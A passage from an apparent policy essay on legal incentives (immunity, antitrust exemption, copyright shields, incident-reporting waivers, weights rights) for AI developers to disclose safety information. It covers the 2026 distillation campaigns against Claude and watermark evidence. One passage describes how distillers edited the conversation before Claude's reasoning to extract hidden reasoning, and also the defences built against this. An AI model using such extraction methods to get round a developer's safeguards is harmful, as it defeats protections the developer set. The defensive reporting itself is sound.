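McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the complete defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. Later amendments removed the presumption as well. Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The Consumer Attorneys had said that courts already took roughly this position. Developers do not have to hire an auditor, but the state must set criteria for expert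 auditors by January 2028, and the auditors may not accept fees that depend on their findings.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported SB 813 and a companion law creating a register of AI auditors. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both because they would add a separate California regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI's support is only weak evidence that a large developer can accept independent auditing without immunity, since the law leaves audits by these auditors voluntary.

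### An antitrust exemption in return for open weights

The closest proposal to a conditional weights right comes from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, because developers would provide the weights themselves. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a fear within the leading labs that working together on safety would attract investigators. The labs have asked Congress for protection. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill that would reduce this risk for legitimate security work.

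The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (October 2026) would give this protection only to labs that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. American companies now release open weights irregularly, so software developers cannot plan around them and often choose Chinese models, a problem the schedule would fix. Because the protection depends on the commitment, the obvious penalty for a missed release is losing the protection. The proposal is not itself a bill.

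The offer's success depends on how much the labs need the antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that they already have several lawful ways to cooperate. If he is right, few labs would give up valuable weights for a little extra legal certainty. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

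The exemption would appeal to closed developers, who want to act together against distillation and would get no help with that from a right limited to the weight file. But labs that cooperate against distillation might also agree on which customers to refuse, and a start-up that no frontier lab will serve is hardly better off than one facing a monopolist. This form of immunity could therefore restrict competition even though it creates no property. Labs could not withdraw weights once they had published them, so the independent evaluation would have to catch dangerous abilities before release.

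### A copyright shield for documentation

Copyright law creates another reason for secrecy. A developer that lists its training data is easier for authors to sue than a rival that conceals it. A large company can treat such lawsuits as a business expense, but a single lawsuit could end a small open project.

The August 2025 draft of Nobel and colleagues' *Unbundling AI Openness* suggested protecting developers from certain copyright claims when they publish components, such as architectural designs and documentation, that help outsiders audit or reproduce a model. Developers would have to follow "responsible practices", and would presumably lose the protection if they stopped. The idea remains an academic suggestion, and the published article reduces it to one option among several and warns that such measures could create loopholes in copyright enforcement.

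If the immunity covered training itself, a developer could copy a library of pirated books, publish good documentation and escape the authors' claims. A narrower rule could leave those claims intact but prevent authors from using the published documentation as evidence. That would remove the penalty for being open without excusing the copying, although authors would object that a disclosure they cannot use in court is of little use to them.

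### The EU's lighter duties for open models

The EU AI Act already exempts developers of open models from some duties. A provider qualifies if it releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. It then doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for businesses that build on the model. The exemption has applied since August 2025. It doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk or, according to the Act's recitals, components that a provider charges for or otherwise monetises.

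Nobel and colleagues complained in their draft that the exemption missed a chance to require transparency about datasets. This is somewhat overstated, because open developers must still meet the Act's copyright duties, including the training summary, but a summary is far less useful than the data. A bigger weakness for safety is that the Act excuses developers from technical documentation in exchange for releasing the weights. Researchers can test the weights themselves, but they cannot learn from them which tests the developer ran or what problems it noticed during training.

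The same exemption will also affect different developers differently. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) analysed how a developer of a general-purpose model chooses what to release when the law sets a penalty and a threshold for counting as open source. They found that how much a higher penalty or threshold changes that choice depends on the model's initial performance. A threshold that persuades the developer of a middling model to open it may have no effect on a frontier lab.

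### What aviation gives pilots who report mistakes

American aviation has exchanged legal relief for safety information for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident about six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting confidential reports in 1975. Pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the following year and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since.

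Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all send reports. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the sender, with a date stamp as proof, and removes identifying details from the rest. FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA discovers a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension on four conditions:

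- The person reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.

NASA receives about 100,000 reports in a normal year and has collected more than two million. It publishes many in a searchable database and alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards. The reports cannot be used to measure how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary and people seeking protection from a penalty have an extra reason to report. NASA does not verify most reports, and its staff cannot question the sender once they have removed the name. It is also unclear how many accidents the system prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades.

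A small change to the earlier calculation about hiding an incident helps to explain why people use the system. Suppose the state rewards a report with some relief, which cuts the developer's cost from c to r, and adds a penalty F for concealment. With p again the chance of discovery, reporting is cheaper than hiding when r is less than p(c + F), which means when

$$F > \frac{r}{p} - c$$

In the earlier example, where c was $30 million and p was 10%, the threshold was $270 million. If relief removes $20 million of the cost, the threshold falls to $70 million. If confidentiality then reduces the remaining cost below $3 million, the developer does better to report even without a penalty. Lowering the cost of honesty can therefore greatly reduce the need for an extremely valuable right or a very large fine.

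AI regulators could copy parts of aviation's reporting system. They could waive their own fines for prompt reports, as the FAA does for pilots, and send the reports to a body with no power to punish. The fines in California and New York are so small that waiving them would be worth little, so confidentiality would probably matter more. But confidentiality is harder to provide in AI because there are only a handful of frontier labs, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots, and a rival could often guess which lab had sent an anonymous report. It might work better to take reports from individual engineers than from companies, if the law also protected the engineers from their employers.

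### The objection that developers want to escape ordinary law

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, opposes any special legal treatment for AI. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Teachout argues that the measures AI companies are requesting, which are antitrust immunity, a dedicated regulator and a ban on state AI laws, would all free them from rules that bind everyone else. Teachout traces the habit of seeking such exemptions to Section 230, the 1996 statute that protects internet platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post. In Teachout's account, it got investors used to companies that did not have to pay for the harm they caused.

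Teachout mainly argues that liability prevents harm before anyone goes to court, because investors will not fund a product likely to lose enormous lawsuits. Liability also produces information, as when lawsuits over missing warnings made drug companies disclose risks that regulators had overlooked. Lawsuits over defective products led to further safety rules. State attorneys general and injured people can sue even if the industry has captured the federal regulator.

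This is a serious problem for the RISE Act in particular. A court can order a developer to hand over internal emails and test results, as it did to Oxbow in the earlier example. If immunity ends the case at the start, nobody outside the company sees those documents. The public would then gain the developer's own model card but lose a way to check whether it was accurate. The bill's exceptions for recklessness and fraud help only if a plaintiff can find enough evidence to begin a case.

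Lawsuits offer only weak protection against catastrophes. They usually come after someone has been hurt, and a company has no financial reason to worry about damages beyond what it owns. This is why Teachout would add further safety laws to liability. The objection is also much weaker against an aviation-style system. When a pilot reports a mistake, the FAA gives up only its own penalty, so an injured passenger can still sue the airline.

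Atkinson, a former lawyer for the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes open models, objects to giving developers legal relief because their models are open. Atkinson argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025) that open developers ask for exemptions from copyright, privacy and contract law although little evidence shows that their models benefit society more than closed ones. Releasing a model does not undo any copying or privacy violation involved in making it, and may spread the harm. Atkinson would allow only a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research under strict conditions. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published by Tech Policy Press, takes a similar view of safety duties. It opposes bans on open models but would require their developers to reduce foreseeable risks like anyone else.

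Atkinson's research exception would attract universities and non-profits, which already publish a good deal. It would do little to change the behaviour of commercial labs, whose models are the most capable and whose safety information is the hardest to get. Exempting developers from reporting or testing duties would be worse, because it would reward openness by giving up the information that a safety policy is meant to obtain.

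### Immunity and property compared

| Benefit | Who bears most of the cost | Who is most attracted | What happens on withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive right in weights | Customers, and companies that build on the model | Open-weight developers who want licence income | Anyone may copy the model |
| Immunity from damages | Injured people, and professionals who use the product | Developers who expect expensive lawsuits | Injured people can sue |
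| Copyright shield | Authors and publishers | Developers whose training data could lead to claims | Authors can sue |
| Antitrust exemption | Customers and excluded rivals, if cooperation becomes collusion | The largest closed labs | Future cooperation becomes risky, but the labs keep what they learned |
| Lighter regulatory duties | The public, which receives less documentation | Small open developers | The duties return |
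| Waived penalties for reported incidents | The state, which gives up fines | Anyone with a mistake to report | The regulator can impose the penalty |

An exclusive right spreads its cost over many customers, while immunity from damages can leave one injured person with the entire loss. A legislature can reduce that loss by compensating victims another way. Since 1988 the United States has paid people injured by certain vaccines from a fund financed by a tax on each dose, and has limited lawsuits against the manufacturers. A similar levy on AI developers would still compensate victims, but a flat levy would do little to make any one developer more careful. The levy would have to rise with a developer's record of harm to replace the deterrent that immunity removes.

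Immunity from damages is also worth most to developers whose products are most likely to hurt people. This is an advantage for disclosure, since the public most needs to know about those products, and closed developers would benefit from immunity too. It is also a drawback for safety, because the developers of the most dangerous products would escape liability. An exclusive right, by contrast, is worth most for a commercially valuable model that others can easily copy, whether or not the model is dangerous.

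Immunity is easier to take away than an exclusive right. Cancelling an exclusive right can help a dangerous model spread, but a developer that loses immunity only faces lawsuits from the people it harmed. A court can also refuse the defence in a single case and leave the rest of the developer's protection in place. The threat of losing immunity works on developers of closed models too, since secrecy does not protect a company from lawsuits by its own customers.

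A legislature that wants to try this approach could begin with penalty relief for prompt incident reports, which takes nothing from victims, authors or rivals. It could also bar plaintiffs from treating the publication of a safety test as an admission of fault, while still letting them prove negligence in other ways. The public could expect to gain from immunity from damages only if it came with much stronger disclosure duties than those in the RISE Act and some other source of compensation.

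## Whether developers would accept the exchange

A developer can always keep its weights secret and ignore the scheme, so it will register a model only if registration pays. The right is worth the copying losses it prevents. Against that, the developer has to set the cost of compliance and whatever its disclosures give away to rivals. Let R be the revenue a model would earn if nobody copied it, s the share that copying takes, e the share of that loss the right prevents, C the cost of testing and filing, and D the damage from disclosure. The developer joins when

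$$R\,s\,e > C + D$$

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model would earn $2 billion and copying would take 10% of that, or $200 million. If legal protection prevents 30% of the loss, it is worth $60 million to the developer. Compliance costs $20 million. If the developer has to publish its disclosures, rivals use them to catch up sooner, which costs it another $100 million. It declines, because accepting would leave it $60 million worse off. If only a regulator sees the disclosures, they cost the developer $10 million, mostly from the risk of a leak, and it accepts because it ends up $30 million better off.

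Developers would therefore accept the exchange most readily when it requires the least public disclosure. In this example, a developer would agree to publish only if the legal right prevented more than 60% of its copying losses, but would agree to file confidentially if the right prevented more than 15%.

How serious this tension is depends on what the developer has to publish. Test scores reveal much less to competitors than a training recipe does, so publishing only scores might cost the developer $30 million in lost customers, and it would still accept the exchange. Test transcripts are a harder case because researchers can judge a model much better from its full answers than from a score, but rivals can train on those answers. A few thousand transcripts would probably add little to what distillers already collect, unless the transcripts included reasoning that the developer normally hides.

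### What companies have preferred in the past

Justice Marshall doubted in *Kewanee* that inventors would reliably choose patents over secrecy, and survey evidence gives that doubt some support. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) draws on a 1994 survey of 1,478 American industrial research laboratories. In most manufacturing industries, companies relied most on secrecy and on reaching the market first to protect their profits from inventions, and emphasised patents least.

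The survey is old and doesn't cover software companies. Patents also require publication, while a conditional right could let developers keep most of their secrets, so the survey is mainly evidence against a scheme that requires heavy public disclosure. But there is no obvious reason to think AI companies value secrecy or a head start less than manufacturers did.

A head start matters a great deal for models because they become outdated quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a campaign by the Chinese lab MiniMax to train on answers from Anthropic's model Claude. When Anthropic released a new version during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Another Chinese lab, Zhipu, was extracting reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026, and by October Anthropic was selling two newer versions, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

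These dates make a short commercial life plausible, though they do not show how fast a model's revenue falls. If revenue halved every six months, a model would earn 75% of its lifetime total in the first year and about 94% in the first two. A five-year right would cover only about 6 percentage points more of that total than a two-year right, so a legislature could choose the shorter term, which is better for follow-on research, and lose very few participants. Slow courts would be a bigger problem than a short term. An injunction that arrived after 18 months would protect only the last eighth of the revenue. The developer could still recover damages for earlier copying if the defendant could pay them.

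### How much copying there is to prevent

The most prominent complaints about copying in 2026 concerned distillation by Chinese labs, and most of the published numbers come from Anthropic. In February, Anthropic accused three labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes further campaigns by seven labs.

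| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

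SenseTime, the seventh lab in the September account, has no figure in either. The September numbers add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total, though the periods differ and Anthropic may have got better at detection. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that, between the February and September accounts, Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges from April 22 to June 5. Either Alibaba's campaign grew much larger after that or Anthropic later traced more of the traffic to Alibaba.

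Exchanges with Claude are hard to convert into lost revenue. Some of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's traffic came from their own customers, whose requests the two labs silently passed to Claude. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already extracted. Anthropic also doesn't sell Claude in China, so it has no sales there to lose.

Distillers are also paying customers, unless they use stolen cards or credentials. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' requests, which amounted to trillions of tokens (the fragments of text by which developers charge). Distillation can therefore raise a developer's revenue at first, but the developer loses revenue later if a distilled model wins customers who would otherwise have paid for the original.

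The size of that later loss depends on how good the rival would have been without distillation. US officials think distillation matters a lot. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that a White House official in July accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. The September advisory from three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. In November, Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

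If those two people are right, s is smaller than the number of exchanges suggests, because a Chinese lab that lost all access to Claude would still sell a competitive model. None of these sources was neutral, since American officials were defending a policy towards China and people close to Chinese developers have reason to credit the developers' own work.

Anthropic's own experiment gives some idea of what distillers gain. According to 许, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Hidden reasoning is clearly worth extracting, but a distiller who gets only the summaries comes within nine points. A legal right would also have to deter copying from summaries, which looks much more like ordinary use.

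The moderate scheme set out earlier covers only the weights file and modified versions of it, so e is zero for distillation. A closed developer would register for protection against theft of the file, and the 2026 disputes offer very little evidence about that.

### Protection that developers get anyway

Developers can also protect themselves. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. New accounts can no longer edit the conversation that precedes Claude's reasoning, which had been a common way to make the model reveal that reasoning. A two-stage detector blocks extraction attempts and, by Anthropic's count, wrongly blocks fewer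 than one request in a thousand. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits and have to pay even for blocked requests.

Cutting harvested reasoning by 90% or more may reduce losses by less than that, because summaries are still useful and distillers can switch to other models. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up on Fable because of its safeguards and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which it considered less well protected.

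Even so, such defences reduce the value a legal right could add. If they prevented half of the $200 million loss in the earlier example, the right would be worth $30 million, exactly what confidential filing costs the developer. If they prevented 90%, the right would be worth $6 million, and no developer would spend $20 million on compliance to get it.

Congress may provide more protection on equally easy terms. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) on April 15. The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must involve evading access controls, using false credentials or breaking terms that forbid such training.

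As introduced, the bill would give the State Department 180 days to identify the foreign entities that had carried out these attacks. The department would publish their names in an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". A committee of several agencies would vote on whether to add attackers to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. The president could also freeze their property in the United States.

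The introduced text would not require developers to do anything in return, such as test models, disclose results or report incidents. They could choose whether to help with the investigation, and the government would need their permission to publish any confidential information they supplied. Developers would also control part of the definition of unauthorised training, because it depends on their own terms of use.

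The bill only partly substitutes for an exclusive right. It gives developers no claim for damages and does not apply to American distillers. It also protects only closed models, so a company that publishes its weights is not covered. A conditional right is most useful to such a company, and the bill would give it another reason to keep its weights private.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22, and the White House issued a memorandum on foreign distillation the next day (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The committee vote was 43 to 0 on an amended text, according to The Lobby's page tracking the bill, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) still urged the federal government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. It faces the same January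 2027 deadline as the RISE Act.

Other proposals would also help developers. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides announced a bill that would let AI companies share information about distillation and other security threats (*Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*). The October bill that Johnson reported would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work on countering distillation.

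Some of this may never happen. Zhou reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) that, as of October, the government had put no Chinese open-weight company on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou adds that David Sacks has suggested that companies' own defences could make government action less urgent. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably not enough against coordinated, state-linked campaigns. So developers still want legal protection from Congress, and Congress can offer it in exchange for transparency and safety duties.

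The government could reserve the new protection for developers who accept safety duties. But it wants to keep dangerous capabilities away from foreign labs no matter who built the model. If it refused to act against a lab that had distilled a careless developer's model, it would punish the developer by helping the lab. Safety duties are easier to attach to private benefits, such as damages or licence income, because withholding those does not harm national security, but H.R. 8283 offers neither.

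### Proving that one model came from another

A right prevents losses only if its holder can prove copying. Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, note that the burden of proof generally lies with the rights holder. Their survey classifies 36 technical methods, and newer ones now exist. A watermark is a hidden signature that identifies a model's owner. A fingerprint, in this literature, is a mark that differs for each recipient, so the owner can tell which customer leaked a copy. This kind of fingerprint is unrelated to the code a registry would compute from a weights file.

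Some watermarks are in the parameters themselves, and the owner needs the suspect's file to read them. Others work through a "trigger set", a group of secret inputs to which the marked model responds in an unexpected way. The owner can then test a suspect model simply by asking it questions. Suppose a model has n secret questions, and an unrelated model would match the marked answer to each with probability q. If the questions are independent, the chance that an unrelated model matches at least m of them is

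$$P = \sum_{k=m}^{n}\binom{n}{k}q^{k}(1-q)^{n-k}$$

Suppose Oxbow, the invented company from the earlier example, had put 20 such questions into its model Tern, each with a 10% chance of an accidental match. If Quay's modified version still gives 10 of the 20 marked answers, the mark remains persuasive, because the probability of at least 10 accidental matches is about 7 in a million.

Quay's lawyers could reply that Oxbow chose the questions after seeing how Quay's model answered. A registry could settle that by keeping the questions in a sealed, dated deposit. The deposit would also help against a copyist who overwrites the owner's mark with its own and claims to have built the model, an attack that Lederer and colleagues describe. It would not help if the copyist removed the mark. An owner also has to suspect a particular model and have some access to it, so a company that uses a copy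 only internally might never face a test.

If someone has copied and lightly modified a model's weights, comparing them with a sealed copy should usually be enough to prove the copying, and watermarks are useful additional evidence. Distillation is harder to prove. Some watermarks are designed to survive it by marking behaviour that the student model learns. But Anthropic based its 2026 accusations mainly on its own records. It traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, technical details of the requests and shared payment methods. Request details also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's published product plans.

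Such records can be good evidence of who collected the answers, but they don't establish which model the lab trained on them or how much that model improved. A court would need to know both to calculate damages, so it would have to see the lab's training records. A statute could help by requiring a defendant to produce those training records once the holder had shown access and close similarity, much as China's highest court made the defendants in the fingertip-recognition case explain the origin of their technology.

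Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Claude's terms of use may not bind such a buyer, but a legal right that covered distillation could. It would also apply to buyers who did not know where the data came from.

### Defendants abroad

All the labs that Anthropic has accused are based in China. A developer that won damages against one of them in an American court could collect from the lab's American property, but a lab with little property there could ignore the judgment unless a Chinese court agreed to enforce it. An injunction could stop American hosting companies from offering the lab's model, but much of the harm would then fall on American customers, while the lab kept selling elsewhere.

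Sanctions are better suited to dealing with foreign distillation than a private right is. The government can put a company on the Entity List without waiting for a developer to win a lawsuit, and losing access to American technology may hurt a Chinese lab more than a damages award it does not intend to pay. Developers may get this protection without accepting transparency and safety duties, and it is probably stronger than the private right they would receive in exchange for those duties.

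### Who would join and who would stay out

The developers most likely to join are companies like Oxbow, which publish their weights and earn their income from licence fees. Suppose one of them would earn $50 million from a model but loses 20% of that to unlicensed hosting. The infringers are mostly businesses selling openly in the developer's own country, so the right might prevent 60% of the $10 million loss, saving $6 million. If compliance costs $2 million and disclosure $1 million, the company gains $3 million by registering. Its disclosures cost little because anyone can already study its weights. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show that a small open developer can have a better reason to join than a closed one with 40 times its revenue.

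The closed developer in the first example would accept confidential filing at a disclosure cost of $10 million. But it would refuse if its tests had revealed a serious danger and it expected the regulator's response to cost another $40 million.

A lab that had distilled a competitor's model would have a particular reason not to register, because an honest summary of its training data would reveal the distillation. Anthropic claims that labs have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but if it is right, the scheme would not cover some of the riskiest models. A developer that uses its most capable model only inside the company would also have no reason to register, since it has released neither weights to copy nor a product to distill.

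## Whether the required disclosures would be informative

A developer that accepts a conditional right could still file documents that nobody learns much from. Patent applicants have been able to do the same for two centuries, and researchers have measured some of what the public gets from their filings.

### What readers learn from patents

Many legal scholars doubt that people read patents to learn about technology. Ouellette (2011), in *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?*, surveyed nanotechnology researchers. Nanotechnology was a demanding test because most work in the young field was basic research and its scientists already had many journals to read. Ouellette reported in IPWatchdog (2013), a patent news site, that 64% of the 211 respondents had read patents. Of those looking for scientific information, 60% found something useful. People who already care about patents may have been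 more likely to respond, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that researchers learn nothing from patents. Ouellette (2017), in *Who reads patents?*, later found that biotechnology and chemistry researchers use patents as a technical source more than researchers in other fields do. Few researchers avoided reading patents for fear of increasing their legal liability.

A survey cannot show whether readers go on to invent more, and this is difficult to measure because a patent publishes an invention and restricts its use at the same time. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, used geography to separate the two effects. Before the internet, people could consult the full collection of US patents only at the Patent Office or in designated libraries. There were 20 such libraries in 1975, and the office then set out to have at least one in every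 state, a goal it reached in 1997. Each new library made patents easier to read in its area, while the exclusive rights stayed the same nationwide.

Furman and colleagues compared areas around new patent libraries with areas around libraries in the same state that held other federal documents. Within 15 miles of a new patent library, patenting rose by 8 to 20%, with a preferred estimate of 18%, or about 3.2 extra patents a year for every 100,000 people. The effect was much weaker more than 50 miles away. The study cannot fully exclude the possibility that librarians applied for patent collections just as local industry was about to grow, but patenting had been similar in both groups of areas beforehand. The increase also came mainly from patents containing words that were new to the region but already in use elsewhere in the country, as one would expect if inventors got ideas from what they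 read. It was largest in chemistry, where patents give particularly specific information.

Earlier publication seems to help too. Under a 1999 law, the United States began publishing most patent applications 18 months after filing, about a year and a half sooner than before. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) compared American patents affected by the change with their European "twins", which were not. The American patents began to attract more citations, and faster. Highly similar patents overlapped less and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that companies were duplicating less of one another's research. A working-paper version also found that research spending rose by 4% at companies whose patents took one standard deviation longer to be granted.

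Applicants who wanted protection only in the United States could still choose secrecy until the patent was granted. Graham and Hegde, in *Disclosing patents' secrets*, examined 1.8 million patents and found that small American inventors who chose secrecy tended to hold the narrowest and least economically important ones. This is mildly encouraging for a voluntary scheme, though these inventors could only delay publication, since getting a patent required it.

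### What applicants leave out

All this evidence concerns access to patents as applicants actually write them. Furman and colleagues compared places with and without easy access to a set of patents, so their result could hold even if every patent left out half of what its author knew. Applicants have good reason to leave things out, since a clear explanation helps competitors and a vague one may support a broader claim. Chien's *Contextualizing Patent Disclosure* describes the average patent as vague and full of legalese.

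Masur and Ouellette (2025), in *Disclosure Puzzles in Patent Law*, trace part of the problem to the disclosure rules themselves. A patent on a device usually also covers later devices that add something to it, so nobody could describe the unlimited range of things it covers. But a patent limited to exactly what the inventor built would be nearly worthless. The law therefore has to let applicants own more than they describe. Masur and Ouellette warn that strategic applicants who have invented nothing, some of them using generative AI, can exploit gaps in the rules to gain rights without providing the disclosure expected in return. They think the Supreme Court's decision in *Amgen* left the main puzzles unsolved.

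A right in weights would avoid this difficulty, at least in the moderate version, because it covers one file and the models made by modifying it. However, it would lose a useful check that patents have. A patent's description has to support its claims, so an applicant who describes too little risks losing the claim. A safety report does not support the claim to a weights file in this way. Unless the statute said in detail what the report must contain, the invented company Oxbow would own the same rights in its model Tern whether it wrote two pages about testing or two hundred.

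Ouellette also argues that the law requires disclosure because it grants patents, rather than granting patents to obtain disclosure. A conditional right, by contrast, would be granted mainly to obtain safety information, so the information would need to be considerably better than what patents provide.

One of Ouellette's remedies would suit AI well. It would require patent holders to answer good-faith questions from skilled researchers trying to reproduce the invention. An outsider who cannot reproduce Oxbow's test score could ask which settings Oxbow used. Oxbow could answer easily, and its answer would quickly show what the report omitted.

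Late disclosures are easier to fix than vague ones. Takenaka's *Inclusive Patents for Open Innovation* argues that waiting 18 months for publication greatly reduces the technical value of a patent. A model could have earned most of its revenue by then, so developers would have to publish its safety results when they release it.

### How much AI developers disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few measures that have tracked AI companies' openness over several years. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and monitoring after release. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time, and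 the companies could then contest the results.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents that the researchers collected |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from all 14 companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from 7 companies; the researchers compiled the other 6 |

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14. The fall in the average score exaggerates the decline in openness, because 55 of the indicators were new in 2025, only nine stayed the same and several became stricter. But companies also cooperated less. Of the companies its researchers contacted, 74% agreed to submit reports in 2024, compared with 30% in 2025. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training computation,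 energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

The rise in 2024 came partly from the researchers asking companies to report on a fixed list of questions. In response, companies revealed new information on about 17 indicators each. A registry with a standard form could bring a similar improvement, and a legal duty might make it last longer than it did under voluntary cooperation.

Safety testing is one of the areas where companies disclose more, but outsiders can do little with the results. Wan and colleagues found that companies often explained their methods too briefly for anyone to reproduce a test. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers could not tell whether a model had already been trained on the test material. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on standard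 tests of responsible AI.

Publishing the weights does not guarantee good documentation either. The five open-weight developers in the index scored better on average than the eight closed ones, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were in the bottom half. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that the safety sections of open-weight models' documents often rely on general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without saying how the model was tested or when its safeguards fail. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its documents covered these subjects.

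The largest closed developers publish long reports, called system cards, on how they tested a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 is over two hundred pages long. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published safety measurements, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in the report.

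OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Programmers can request a dated version of GPT-5, but the card does not say which dated version produced the results. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while it changed the model behind it through ten releases. Anthropic came closest to fully linking its results to a specific version because it named a fixed one, though some of its figures on dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions. One person did the scoring, using only public evidence, and a co-author then audited the evidence. Companies may well have internal records that show which version produced each result, but outsiders cannot see them.

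### How developers revise their safety frameworks

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks, the documents at the centre of the American state laws, and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected, for example, the threshold for acting, the strength of the obligation or the consequence of a test result. Zhu then checked whether a reader of the developer's own account of the revision would learn of each change.

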